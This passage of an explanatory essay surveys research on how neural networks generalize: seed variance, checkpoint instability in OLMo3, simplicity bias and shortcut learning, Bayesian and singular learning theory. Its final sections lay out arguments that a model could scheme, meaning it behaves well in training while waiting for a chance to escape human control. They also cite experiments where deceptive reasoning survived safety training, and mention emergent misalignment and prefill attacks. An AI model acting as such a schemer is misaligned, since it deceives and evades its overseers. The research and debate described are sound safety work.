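These differences may be only noise. Retrained models always vary a little on any finite test, and a few faulty examples could make one seed look better than another. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. After full training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. He estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores, which implies that true accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

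Nearly all runs are equally accurate on inputs from the same source as the test set, which is good news for ordinary applications. But when Jordan tested models on inputs from a different source, the runs did differ in true accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern with a simpler check. The variation between ResNet-50 copies was compatible with randomly scattered errors on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.203) but too large for that on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

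More recent systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings to adapt a speech-recognition system based on a two-billion-parameter language model. Across six random seeds, the share of words the system got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from a different source. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score on Common Voice.

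All six runs began with identical parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained in a repeat with four seeds and no dropout. Ginjala and colleagues think data order is the likely main cause, but they did not control for small differences in how the hardware added up numbers. Doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. Six runs of one kind of system are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and some of that spread reflects harder recordings rather than a change of source.

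### Sudden changes within one training run

Developers also choose when to stop training, and ordinary scores may not settle that choice. They regularly save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and any checkpoint could become the released model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the checkpoints of two families of open language models, OLMo3 and Apertus. The developers of OLMo3 had released hundreds of checkpoints and those of Apertus more than 40, enough to follow the models' behaviour in detail.

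One of their tests, "answer+1", gives the model a list of 32 solved arithmetic problems whose correct answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem might be 68 − 62. A model that continues the sequence answers 33, and one that subtracts answers 6. The 32 examples act as a tiny training set that both rules fit perfectly, and the last problem shows which rule the model follows.

OLMo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% on this test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion, although the amount of training text grew by less than 1% each time. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets, covering mathematics problems, general knowledge and text classification, remained stable throughout pretraining.

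Wen and colleagues found similar jumps in several other tests. In one, the examples included only claims that are obviously true or false, while the test questions concerned surprising truths or popular misconceptions. Answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true both fit the examples, and checkpoints alternated between the two. In another, the model was given roughly 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure. From two trillion training tokens onward, OLMo3-32B could name one of these figures about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. There were only five questions for each figure, so this result deserves less weight than the arithmetic result.

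The jumps also affected what checkpoints learned later. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on code with security flaws, which is known to have this effect, and then measured the probability the models assigned to harmful answers to general questions. The same fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

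The researchers also took two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one that did well on their tests and one that did poorly, and gave both the same general post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The stronger checkpoint, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, scored 53% for robustness against attacks in which a user supplies the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The weaker one, taken after 4.9 trillion tokens, scored 21%. The extra pretraining had not made the model safer, although this compares only two checkpoints, chosen because their test results differed.

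### Explanations for the jumps

Wen and colleagues consider several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy tests.** If evaluation were generally unreliable, the ordinary datasets should have fluctuated too, and they did not.
- **Badly formatted answers.** For most of the tests, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the candidate answers, so a model could not fail by phrasing its answer in an unexpected way.
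- **An abrupt measure.** A smooth change in probability can look like a jump if only the top answer counts. The jumps remained when the researchers plotted the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule for the efficient use of computing power recommends for their size.
- **Unstable training steps.** A single further step left the behaviour almost unchanged, even with an unusually large step size. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not eliminate them.

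The last test is less conclusive than the others. The checkpoints that scored 81% and 0% are about 20 billion tokens apart, so the model could have drifted gradually over many steps, each harmless on its own. All the questions in the "answer+1" test also share one format, in which two strong tendencies compete, so a moderate change in their relative strength could reverse nearly every answer at once. That would help explain the drop to 0%, but the change still did not show up in the ordinary scores.

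They hypothesize that the parts of a network that carry out general methods compete for limited capacity with parts that copy shallow patterns, and that recent training text affects which prevail. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on text selected for its effect in the original run. Text associated with pattern-copying made the model copy more consistently, and text associated with calculation made it calculate more consistently, while randomly chosen text left it switching between the two. They tried this on only one model and one test, and call it preliminary.

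Scale reduces the jumps but does not remove them. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 often kept following the shallow pattern throughout pretraining, for example when it had to count letters after examples that all had the same answer. The 32-billion-parameter version learned the general rule more often and lost it mainly on harder tasks. But larger models use more computation per token, and when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

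A model's score on one test also only weakly predicted its score on another. Two of the datasets involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, with the labels deliberately swapped in the examples. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores on these two was 0.43, and between such tasks and classification by topic it was near zero. The correlations were higher for larger models. The researchers also could not reliably identify the good checkpoints by measuring how simple their internal workings were. Several measures correlated with success at between 0.35 and 0.56 on average, but even a random measure reached 0.4 because the researchers had picked the best layer of the network for each measure.

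### What agreement between runs is worth

When models with the same score behave differently, the score did not determine their behaviour. Developers can detect this without labels by running two copies on inputs from D* and counting disagreements. If the copies disagree on a fraction q of the inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so their average error is at least q/2. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet, which implies an average error of at least 25%.

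The actual error was 74%. The bound was so low because two models that give the same wrong answer don't disagree. Disagreement therefore sets only a lower limit on error, and two models that never disagree could both be always right or always wrong.

McCoy's experiment includes cases close to the second extreme. For example, "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers. All 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on examples of this type, so they almost always agreed on the wrong answer. All 100 were also wrong on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary MNLI examples, although some of those 526 were probably mislabelled.

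Models trained from different seeds can all behave badly in the same way for two reasons. A high score may have required the behaviour, as with the ink marks. Or the data may have allowed several rules, and the inductive bias led to the same one every time. If that bias strongly favoured whiteness over the shape of a dog, a hundred seeds would all produce the snow rule, and the experiment would find no variation. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their method a conservative indicator, since changing the seed reaches only some of the models that would score equally well.

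Good behaviour in every run is more reassuring, but only about the behaviour tested. If ten seeds all pass a stress test, up to 26% of seeds could still fail it, at 95% confidence, by the calculation used for a perfect test score.

Larger models may agree more often. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of language models pretrained from different seeds first grow apart and then slowly become more alike, but that this second phase never occurs in smaller models. Emergent misalignment also varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better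 in general.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways to make runs more consistent. One is to train on data that cover more kinds of sentence. The other is to use models with a stronger inductive bias, since children who hear very different sentences still arrive at similar grammars. A stronger bias would make runs learn the same rule, but whether that was the intended rule would depend on what the bias favoured.

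## What neural networks prefer when the data leave a choice

If a hundred training runs all produce the snow rule for huskies, and the dog rule would have fitted D equally well, something other than the labels must have determined the result. Several parts of the training procedure contribute to this inductive bias.

A network's architecture, or layout, makes some rules easier to represent than others. A convolutional network, a standard design for photographs, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so if it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can also detect it in the others. Initialization sets the random starting parameters, which make some rules easier to reach than others. The optimizer then adjusts the parameters, usually with a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the downhill direction of the loss from a small random batch of examples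 at each step. Regularization is a deliberate addition to training, such as weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. For language models, pretraining also matters because fine-tuning starts from what the model has already learned.

### Networks that can memorize anything

The traditional explanation for good generalization was limited capacity. A model that can represent only a few rules is unlikely to fit a large dataset by accident, so one that does fit has probably found a real pattern.

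Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A network called Inception still matched the random labels on 100% of the training images. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. When they repeated the experiment on ImageNet, with a million random labels in 1,000 categories, a larger version of the network fitted 95.2% of the labels.

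A network that can memorize random labels could also have memorized the true ones. But when trained on the true labels, the same Inception network scored 85.75% on test images without weight decay or random cropping of the training images. Adding both raised the score to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. Architecture made a much larger difference. A plain network of similar size, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, also fitted the training images perfectly but scored only 52.39% on the test images.

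Capacity alone therefore cannot explain why networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of these results, points out that the set of rules available to the network is not simple, since it includes rules that fit pure noise. If simplicity explains why the network still generalizes well, the explanation must lie in which of those rules training tends to return.

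### The odds between two rules

Bayes' rule gives an idealized account of how such a preference combines with data. Let P(f) be the prior probability of a rule f. For a neural network, a natural choice is the probability that the network computes f when its parameters are drawn at random. For two rules f₁ and f₂, the odds after seeing D are

P(f₁ | D) / P(f₂ | D) = [ P(D | f₁) / P(D | f₂) ] × [ P(f₁) / P(f₂) ].

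If both rules fit D equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a rule's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its description. A rule 10 bits shorter than its rival then starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in its favour, and keeps them however many examples D contains, as long as the two rules agree on all of them.

Labels on which the rules disagree quickly overcome the shorter rule's 10-bit advantage. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and a new label supports the longer rule. That label had a probability of 0.99 if the longer rule is true and 0.01 if the shorter one is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the longer rule by 99. The shorter rule is still ahead by about 10 to 1. A second such label brings the total factor to 9,801, which puts the longer rule ahead by nearly 10 to 1.

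Each such label favours the dog rule by log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. Suppose the dog rule takes 5,000 more bits than the snow rule to express in the network's terms, and one training photograph in 1,000 shows a husky on grass. The dog rule then needs about 755 of these photographs to make up the difference, which requires a training set of about 755,000.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the same trade-off in terms of compression. Like Goldblum and colleagues, they add the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs. A more complex rule is longer but shortens the corrections, and it shortens them more as the number of examples grows. Their theory therefore predicts that learners will move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as data increase, and networks did so on a partly artificial benchmark. The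 theory also predicts that a smaller dataset can keep a network from learning complex features that are unreliable cues from the training environment.

Real training departs from the Bayesian picture in several ways. SGD follows the loss downhill from one starting point instead of weighing every rule against the data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the random variation between batches would make SGD sample from the Bayesian distribution only if that variation stayed constant during training, were equally strong in all directions, and had the right overall size. Training may also stop long before SGD settles into that distribution. And a network with enough capacity can keep a short rule that some labels contradict and memorize the exceptions.

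### What random networks compute

The calculation assumed that shorter rules have higher prior probability. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this assumption on a network small enough to study directly, with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

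A few functions appeared again and again. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The observed frequencies fitted a simple formula well, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Sampling could confirm only the upper part of this range, so the rest is an extrapolation.

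All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

K̃(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of f. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound holds if the procedure that turns parameters into functions is simple and many parameter settings produce the same function. Under the bound, a complex function cannot have high probability, though a simple function may still be rare. The bound describes the form any bias must take, but it does not prove that a given network is biased. The evidence that this network was biased came from the sampling.

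A network whose parameters are all binary switches gives a rough picture of the bias. If a function requires particular settings of 20 switches and leaves the others free, setting every switch at random produces it with probability 2⁻²⁰. For a function that requires 60, the probability is 2⁻⁶⁰.

The preference for simple functions might merely accompany some other property that makes networks generalize. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of the preference. They used a type of network in which larger initial parameters weaken it, and trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The network with the stronger preference did much better than the one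 with the weaker preference when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network made its simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this bias was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function falls about as fast, complex functions are together more probable than simple ones. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), says that the successful bias exactly counteracts this growth.

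The strong bias also had a drawback, because on the three targets examined closely, the strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the true one.

### How much the optimizer adds

In these experiments, much of the bias was present in the network before training began. Researchers still disagree about whether SGD adds much. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starts, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all the training labels. They counted how often the trained networks produced each complete set of labels for a test set. They then estimated how often random parameters that fitted the training data would produce the same labels.

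The two sets of probabilities matched closely for several architectures, optimizers and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias, although the optimizer and batch size had small, measurable effects. Their estimate for random parameters used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

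In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) avoided the approximation by drawing random parameters until a network fitted the training set. Making networks wider improved those trained with SGD but hardly affected those found by random drawing, so SGD must have contributed to the improvement. Making networks deeper made both kinds worse, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. But random drawing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, and theirs had at most 32 examples.

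In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the size of the training set explains the disagreement. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate, without relying on blind guessing, how many parameter settings fit every training example and reach each level of test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, for the smallest of their three networks. It compares the most common accuracy among these settings with the accuracy that full-batch gradient descent achieved. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

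| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's advantage on MNIST fell from 30 points to 13.5 as the training set grew. It generally shrank for the other networks too, though not always steadily. With a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The networks were small, and each parameter could take only two values, so the result may not carry over to modern systems.

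This dispute matters little for the second premise of the argument. Whether the preference comes from the architecture or from SGD, it determines which rule a network learns when several fit the labels equally well. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to change the preference and needs to know which part of the procedure to alter. These experiments cannot fully answer that question, because they tested networks only on inputs from the same source as the training data.

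### Counting the parameters that nearly fit

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more precise account of why some solutions take up more of the parameter space than others. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the definition of "nearly optimal" tightens. When ε is small, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

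Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε = 0.0001 form a disc that covers about 0.008% of the square of possible settings. The disc's area is proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², then w₂ can take any value, and the good settings form a strip that covers 1% of the square. The strip's area is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks can have a much smaller λ because many settings of their parameters compute the same function.

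Watanabe's formula shows how λ competes with the fit to the data. For a region of parameter space around one solution,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, and log is the natural logarithm. F is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the total weight that Bayes' rule gives the region, so a region with lower F is more probable. (The full formula also includes −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number that describes the shape of the region, and a remainder that stays bounded.)

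Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but one has λ = 10 and the other λ = 12. The formula gives odds of n² to 1 in favour of the first, which is 10,000 to 1 after 100 examples and 100 million to 1 after 10,000. Unlike the earlier odds between two rules with equal fit, which stayed constant, these odds grow with more data, because the fit must be closer and the region with the larger λ shrinks faster. More data of the same kind can therefore strengthen an unwanted preference.

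If the second solution has a lower loss, it eventually becomes more probable as the number of examples grows. If its loss is lower by 0.01 per example, the first solution is still about 45 times as probable after 1,000 examples. The two are equally probable at around 1,460 examples, and by 10,000 the second is overwhelmingly more probable. These figures ignore the smaller terms in the formula, which *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes can also affect which solution is more probable.

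According to *Patterning* (2026), λ determines which algorithm the Bayesian posterior favours among those with equal loss. The labels leave this choice open, but the result applies to Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A bias towards simplicity helps when the true rule is simple and no simpler rule fits D. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when several features predict the label and the simplest is not the one designers would want. In one of their artificial datasets, each example had 50 numbers. The first was negative for one class and positive for the other, so one threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 also determined the class,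 but the classes alternated in five bands along its range, so using it required four thresholds.

The trained networks relied entirely on the first of the 50 numbers, although combining all 50 would have made them harder to fool. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the first number between examples, performance fell to chance, but shuffling the other 49 changed neither performance nor the networks' confidence. The networks were capable of using the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

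The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when there was no digit. A person asked to label new images might reasonably have used the vehicle instead.

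In these cases, both kinds of feature fitted the data about equally well. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on the test. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions. A Bayesian learner with enough data would have switched to a complex feature. Training several networks and averaging their outputs did not help, because none of the networks used the complex features.

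Shah and colleagues built their datasets to make simplicity easy to measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such work had to use partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The experiments by Shah and colleagues show that the bias can be extreme, but not how often it is in ordinary data.

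However, there is good evidence of shortcuts in ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. A network might therefore mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled. Geirhos and other colleagues wrote about such shortcuts more generally in 2020.

Such findings suggest being suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution probably doesn't exist, and an apparent one most likely relies on superficial features of the training data. This is compatible with the world having simple laws, since a simple law can still be hard to apply to pixels.

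### Easy to find or good at predicting

Networks rely on texture and background possibly in part because these fill so much of an image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

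Researchers generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally predictive. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. To measure bias, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, which would also rely on it to some extent. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, networks favoured it even if it was less predictive.

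Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, had little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and additional layers increased it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that two-layer networks with a common type of nonlinear unit have the bias and that linear two-layer networks do not.

They found the same effect with simple pictures. Each contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave evidence about the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour was the better guide. This is relevant to the husky on snow, because the background often covers more of a photograph than the animal does.

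The two properties are hard to separate outside a designed experiment. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased. The measure could also miss a shortcut when there was more than one. A collection of bird photographs used to study reliance on backgrounds contained a second shortcut because most of the birds were land birds. Developers who remove the shortcut they know about may therefore leave another in place.

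A stronger bias towards simplicity can improve performance on some off-distribution inputs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of large image models pretrained on pictures and captions, and varied the strength of the bias during fine-tuning. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from a different source but were worse at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. These results may differ from Shah's because CLIP had already learned useful features before fine-tuning.

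### Easy features in language

Direct evidence about language models is harder to obtain. Drawing random parameters until a network fits the data is impractical even for small image classifiers once there are more than a few dozen training examples, so nobody can measure the prior of a model with billions of parameters this way. Researchers can still sample the outputs of untrained models, and *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, generate sequences of low complexity when their parameters are random.

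A sentence often gives several clues to its next word, such as a stock phrase, a grammatical template, the style, the topic or the meaning. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that learning any one of these improves a language model's predictions and lowers the loss, even if the model has not learned the deeper features. A low loss on an example may therefore mean only that the model has found the easiest clue. To counter this bias toward easy features, the paper proposes training a small model briefly, identifying the examples it does not learn early, and including these more often when training the main model. This should make the learning of easy and difficult features more even, but it gives the model no information about which feature the designers intended.

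The bias can also prevent a transformer from learning a pattern at all. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of selected bits are ones. Parity is hard to learn in small steps because, if the bits are random, knowing only some of the selected bits gives no information about the answer. The paper cites a 2026 study in which transformers failed to learn from specially constructed datasets with noisy labels because of their extreme preference for simpler functions. These are artificial problems for small models, so the results are better evidence of a tendency of the architecture than of how a commercial chatbot behaves.

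In large pretrained models, the preference can change during training. The OLMo3 checkpoints that alternated between continuing a sequence and doing the arithmetic had the same architecture and came from a single training run. We therefore cannot predict from architecture alone which rule such a model will prefer.

### Simple for this network

In all these results, "simple" means simple for a particular network. Teney and colleagues found that the bias towards low complexity depends on common components, including the type of nonlinear unit and the connections that let signals skip layers, so a function that is likely under one architecture may be unlikely under another. They could weaken or remove the bias by changing such components, which helped networks learn complex functions such as remainders after division and could reduce reliance on shortcuts.

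Pretraining also changes which rules are simple to learn. To learn the dog rule, an untrained network would have to build a detector for wolf-like animals. A pretrained model that already has one may need only a small adjustment to use it. Training on the same photographs could therefore favour the snow rule in the untrained network and the dog rule in the pretrained one.

This gives some reason for optimism about models pretrained on human language and images, since they may already represent many of the concepts people use. But a model may not rely on a concept it represents. All 100 of McCoy's fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained parameters, yet only some learned to rely much on word order.

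Krueger (2021) argues in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* that networks tend to solve tasks with features very different from the ones people notice, and that this is a major cause of their poor off-distribution performance. Which features are simple for a network depends on its components, starting parameters and earlier training, and these features may or may not match what people find natural. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that this makes the network's prior the wrong one to rely on when safety is at stake.

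## Two arguments that this prior is wrong for safety

There are two arguments that the inductive bias of neural networks, which nobody chose for safety, is probably a bad one to rely on when mistakes are dangerous. The first is that a capable model could behave well in training while pursuing any of a vast number of goals, hardly any of which are what its designers intended. The second, from Christiano, is that the best predictor a flexible learner can find may be a program that does its own reasoning, and people may have little reason to trust such a program on questions whose answers they cannot check.

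### Models with goals

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) introduces the worry with a comparison from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help. Others want to please the child, and will make the business look healthy whether or not it is. A third group wants control of the business for their own purposes. All of the candidates may behave the same way while the child is choosing.

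Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned if, like the candidates who want control, it does well in training because this serves an aim it can pursue later. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 report on the possibility, calls such a model a schemer. A schemer is an extreme kind of unintended alternative. It gives the right answers on D and on any held-out test from the same source, but acts differently once it has a good enough opportunity.

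The first premise of the counting argument is that a capable model has some goal and understands its own situation. Carlsmith says a model has a goal if we can understand it well as making and carrying out plans to reach some objective, using what it has learned about the world. It understands its situation if it has learned that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. He expects this understanding by default in systems that do practical work in contact with the internet, because that understanding is useful and the information is easy to find. He assumes for the sake of the argument that models will have goals, but does not consider this assumption harmless.

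Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this premise, by counting goals, assumes a model with a slot that could hold any of them while the rest of the model stayed the same. They think training is unlikely to produce such a slot, since a planner that can serve any goal must carry a lot of information that is useless for its current one. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as a goal.

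Even if a system contains an explicit objective, knowing that objective may help little in predicting what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N were very large, the classifier would pick an odd plan that happened to get an extreme score, rather than a cunning plot against lawyers. The plan might, for example, be to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

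Carlsmith also expects goals in networks to be messy, and he grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose, figurative sense. But people act on goals they represent explicitly. Someone who wants to be in New York works out that this requires a flight and buys a ticket. If developers train models to plan like this, the first premise is true enough for the argument to rely on.

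### Why almost any goal might do

The second premise is that a huge variety of goals would lead such a model to behave well in training. Suppose a model's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it pursued paperclips during training, training would change its parameters and, with them, its goal. If it instead did whatever training rewards, the goal might survive until the model could act on it. The same reasoning applies to a goal about staples or happiness, as long as the goal concerns events later than those that training rewards.

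Carlsmith is not sure that this strategy would work, because training keeps changing a model even when it behaves well. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually rewires his brain to make him stack better, and thinks he might end up caring about bricks. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out to him that once a model is scheming, its behaviour is the same whatever its goal is. Training therefore does nothing to preserve the goal, which could drift from paperclips to something else. A model able to foresee this would have less reason to scheme. The goal also has to last until the model, or a later one with similar aims, has a realistic chance of escaping human control. These doubts mean that scheming makes sense for fewer goals, although a very ambitious goal might justify it even if success is unlikely.

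The third premise is that far fewer goals produce good behaviour without scheming. Hubinger illustrates this by asking what sort of person would follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ would, because in Christian belief he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther would, because he is determined to find out what the Bible requires and do it. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is the prudent bet, would follow it to avoid hell. There is only one possible Christ, and there are several possible Luthers, because there is more than one way to identify the right book. There are an enormous number of possible Pascals, because Pascal would want to avoid hell whatever else he cared about.

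Hubinger restates the comparison in terms of description length. He divides a hypothetical model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and an objective. Every model that does well needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the differences in length come from the objective. A Christ has to contain a full description of what the designers want, while a Pascal needs only some long-term goal, which can have a very short description. The Pascal's advantage therefore grows with the complexity of what the designers want.

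Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small. A model must understand its designers' wishes to act on them, so even a schemer must contain a description of those wishes. An honest model needs only a pointer to that description. If a model knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one bit per parameter, that is 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or one in 20 billion.

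This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, even though 50 bits are a negligible share of the model's capacity. The odds depend on the difference in length between the two pointers, which could be close to zero, and not on how large that difference is relative to the whole model.

Scheming also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that it should play along, keep checking whether its opportunity has come, and keep its story consistent under scrutiny. Hubinger accepts that this counts against deceptive models but doubts that it will prevent them, since more computation improves performance, which is why developers build larger models. He cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest model that could fit the training data did worse on new text than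 models of any other size.

In 2024 he also pointed to experiments in which researchers deliberately trained language models to reason deceptively. Later safety training removed this reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics replied that reasoning trained in directly may respond to training quite differently from reasoning that a model develops to serve some other goal. The experiments do show that the need for extra computation is not always enough to make training eliminate such reasoning.

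### The same count for addition

The final premise turns the count into a probability. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a case in which the answer is known. In an earlier experiment, a network had learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of input-output rules that fit all the examples is

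19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

a number with about 430 million digits. A rule picked evenly from this collection would get a new sum right about once in 19,999 attempts. By the logic of the count, the network should almost certainly have failed on new sums, but it generalized.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent many of the bad rules. They added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. It had avoided the bad networks even though they were usually close to the good one in parameter space.

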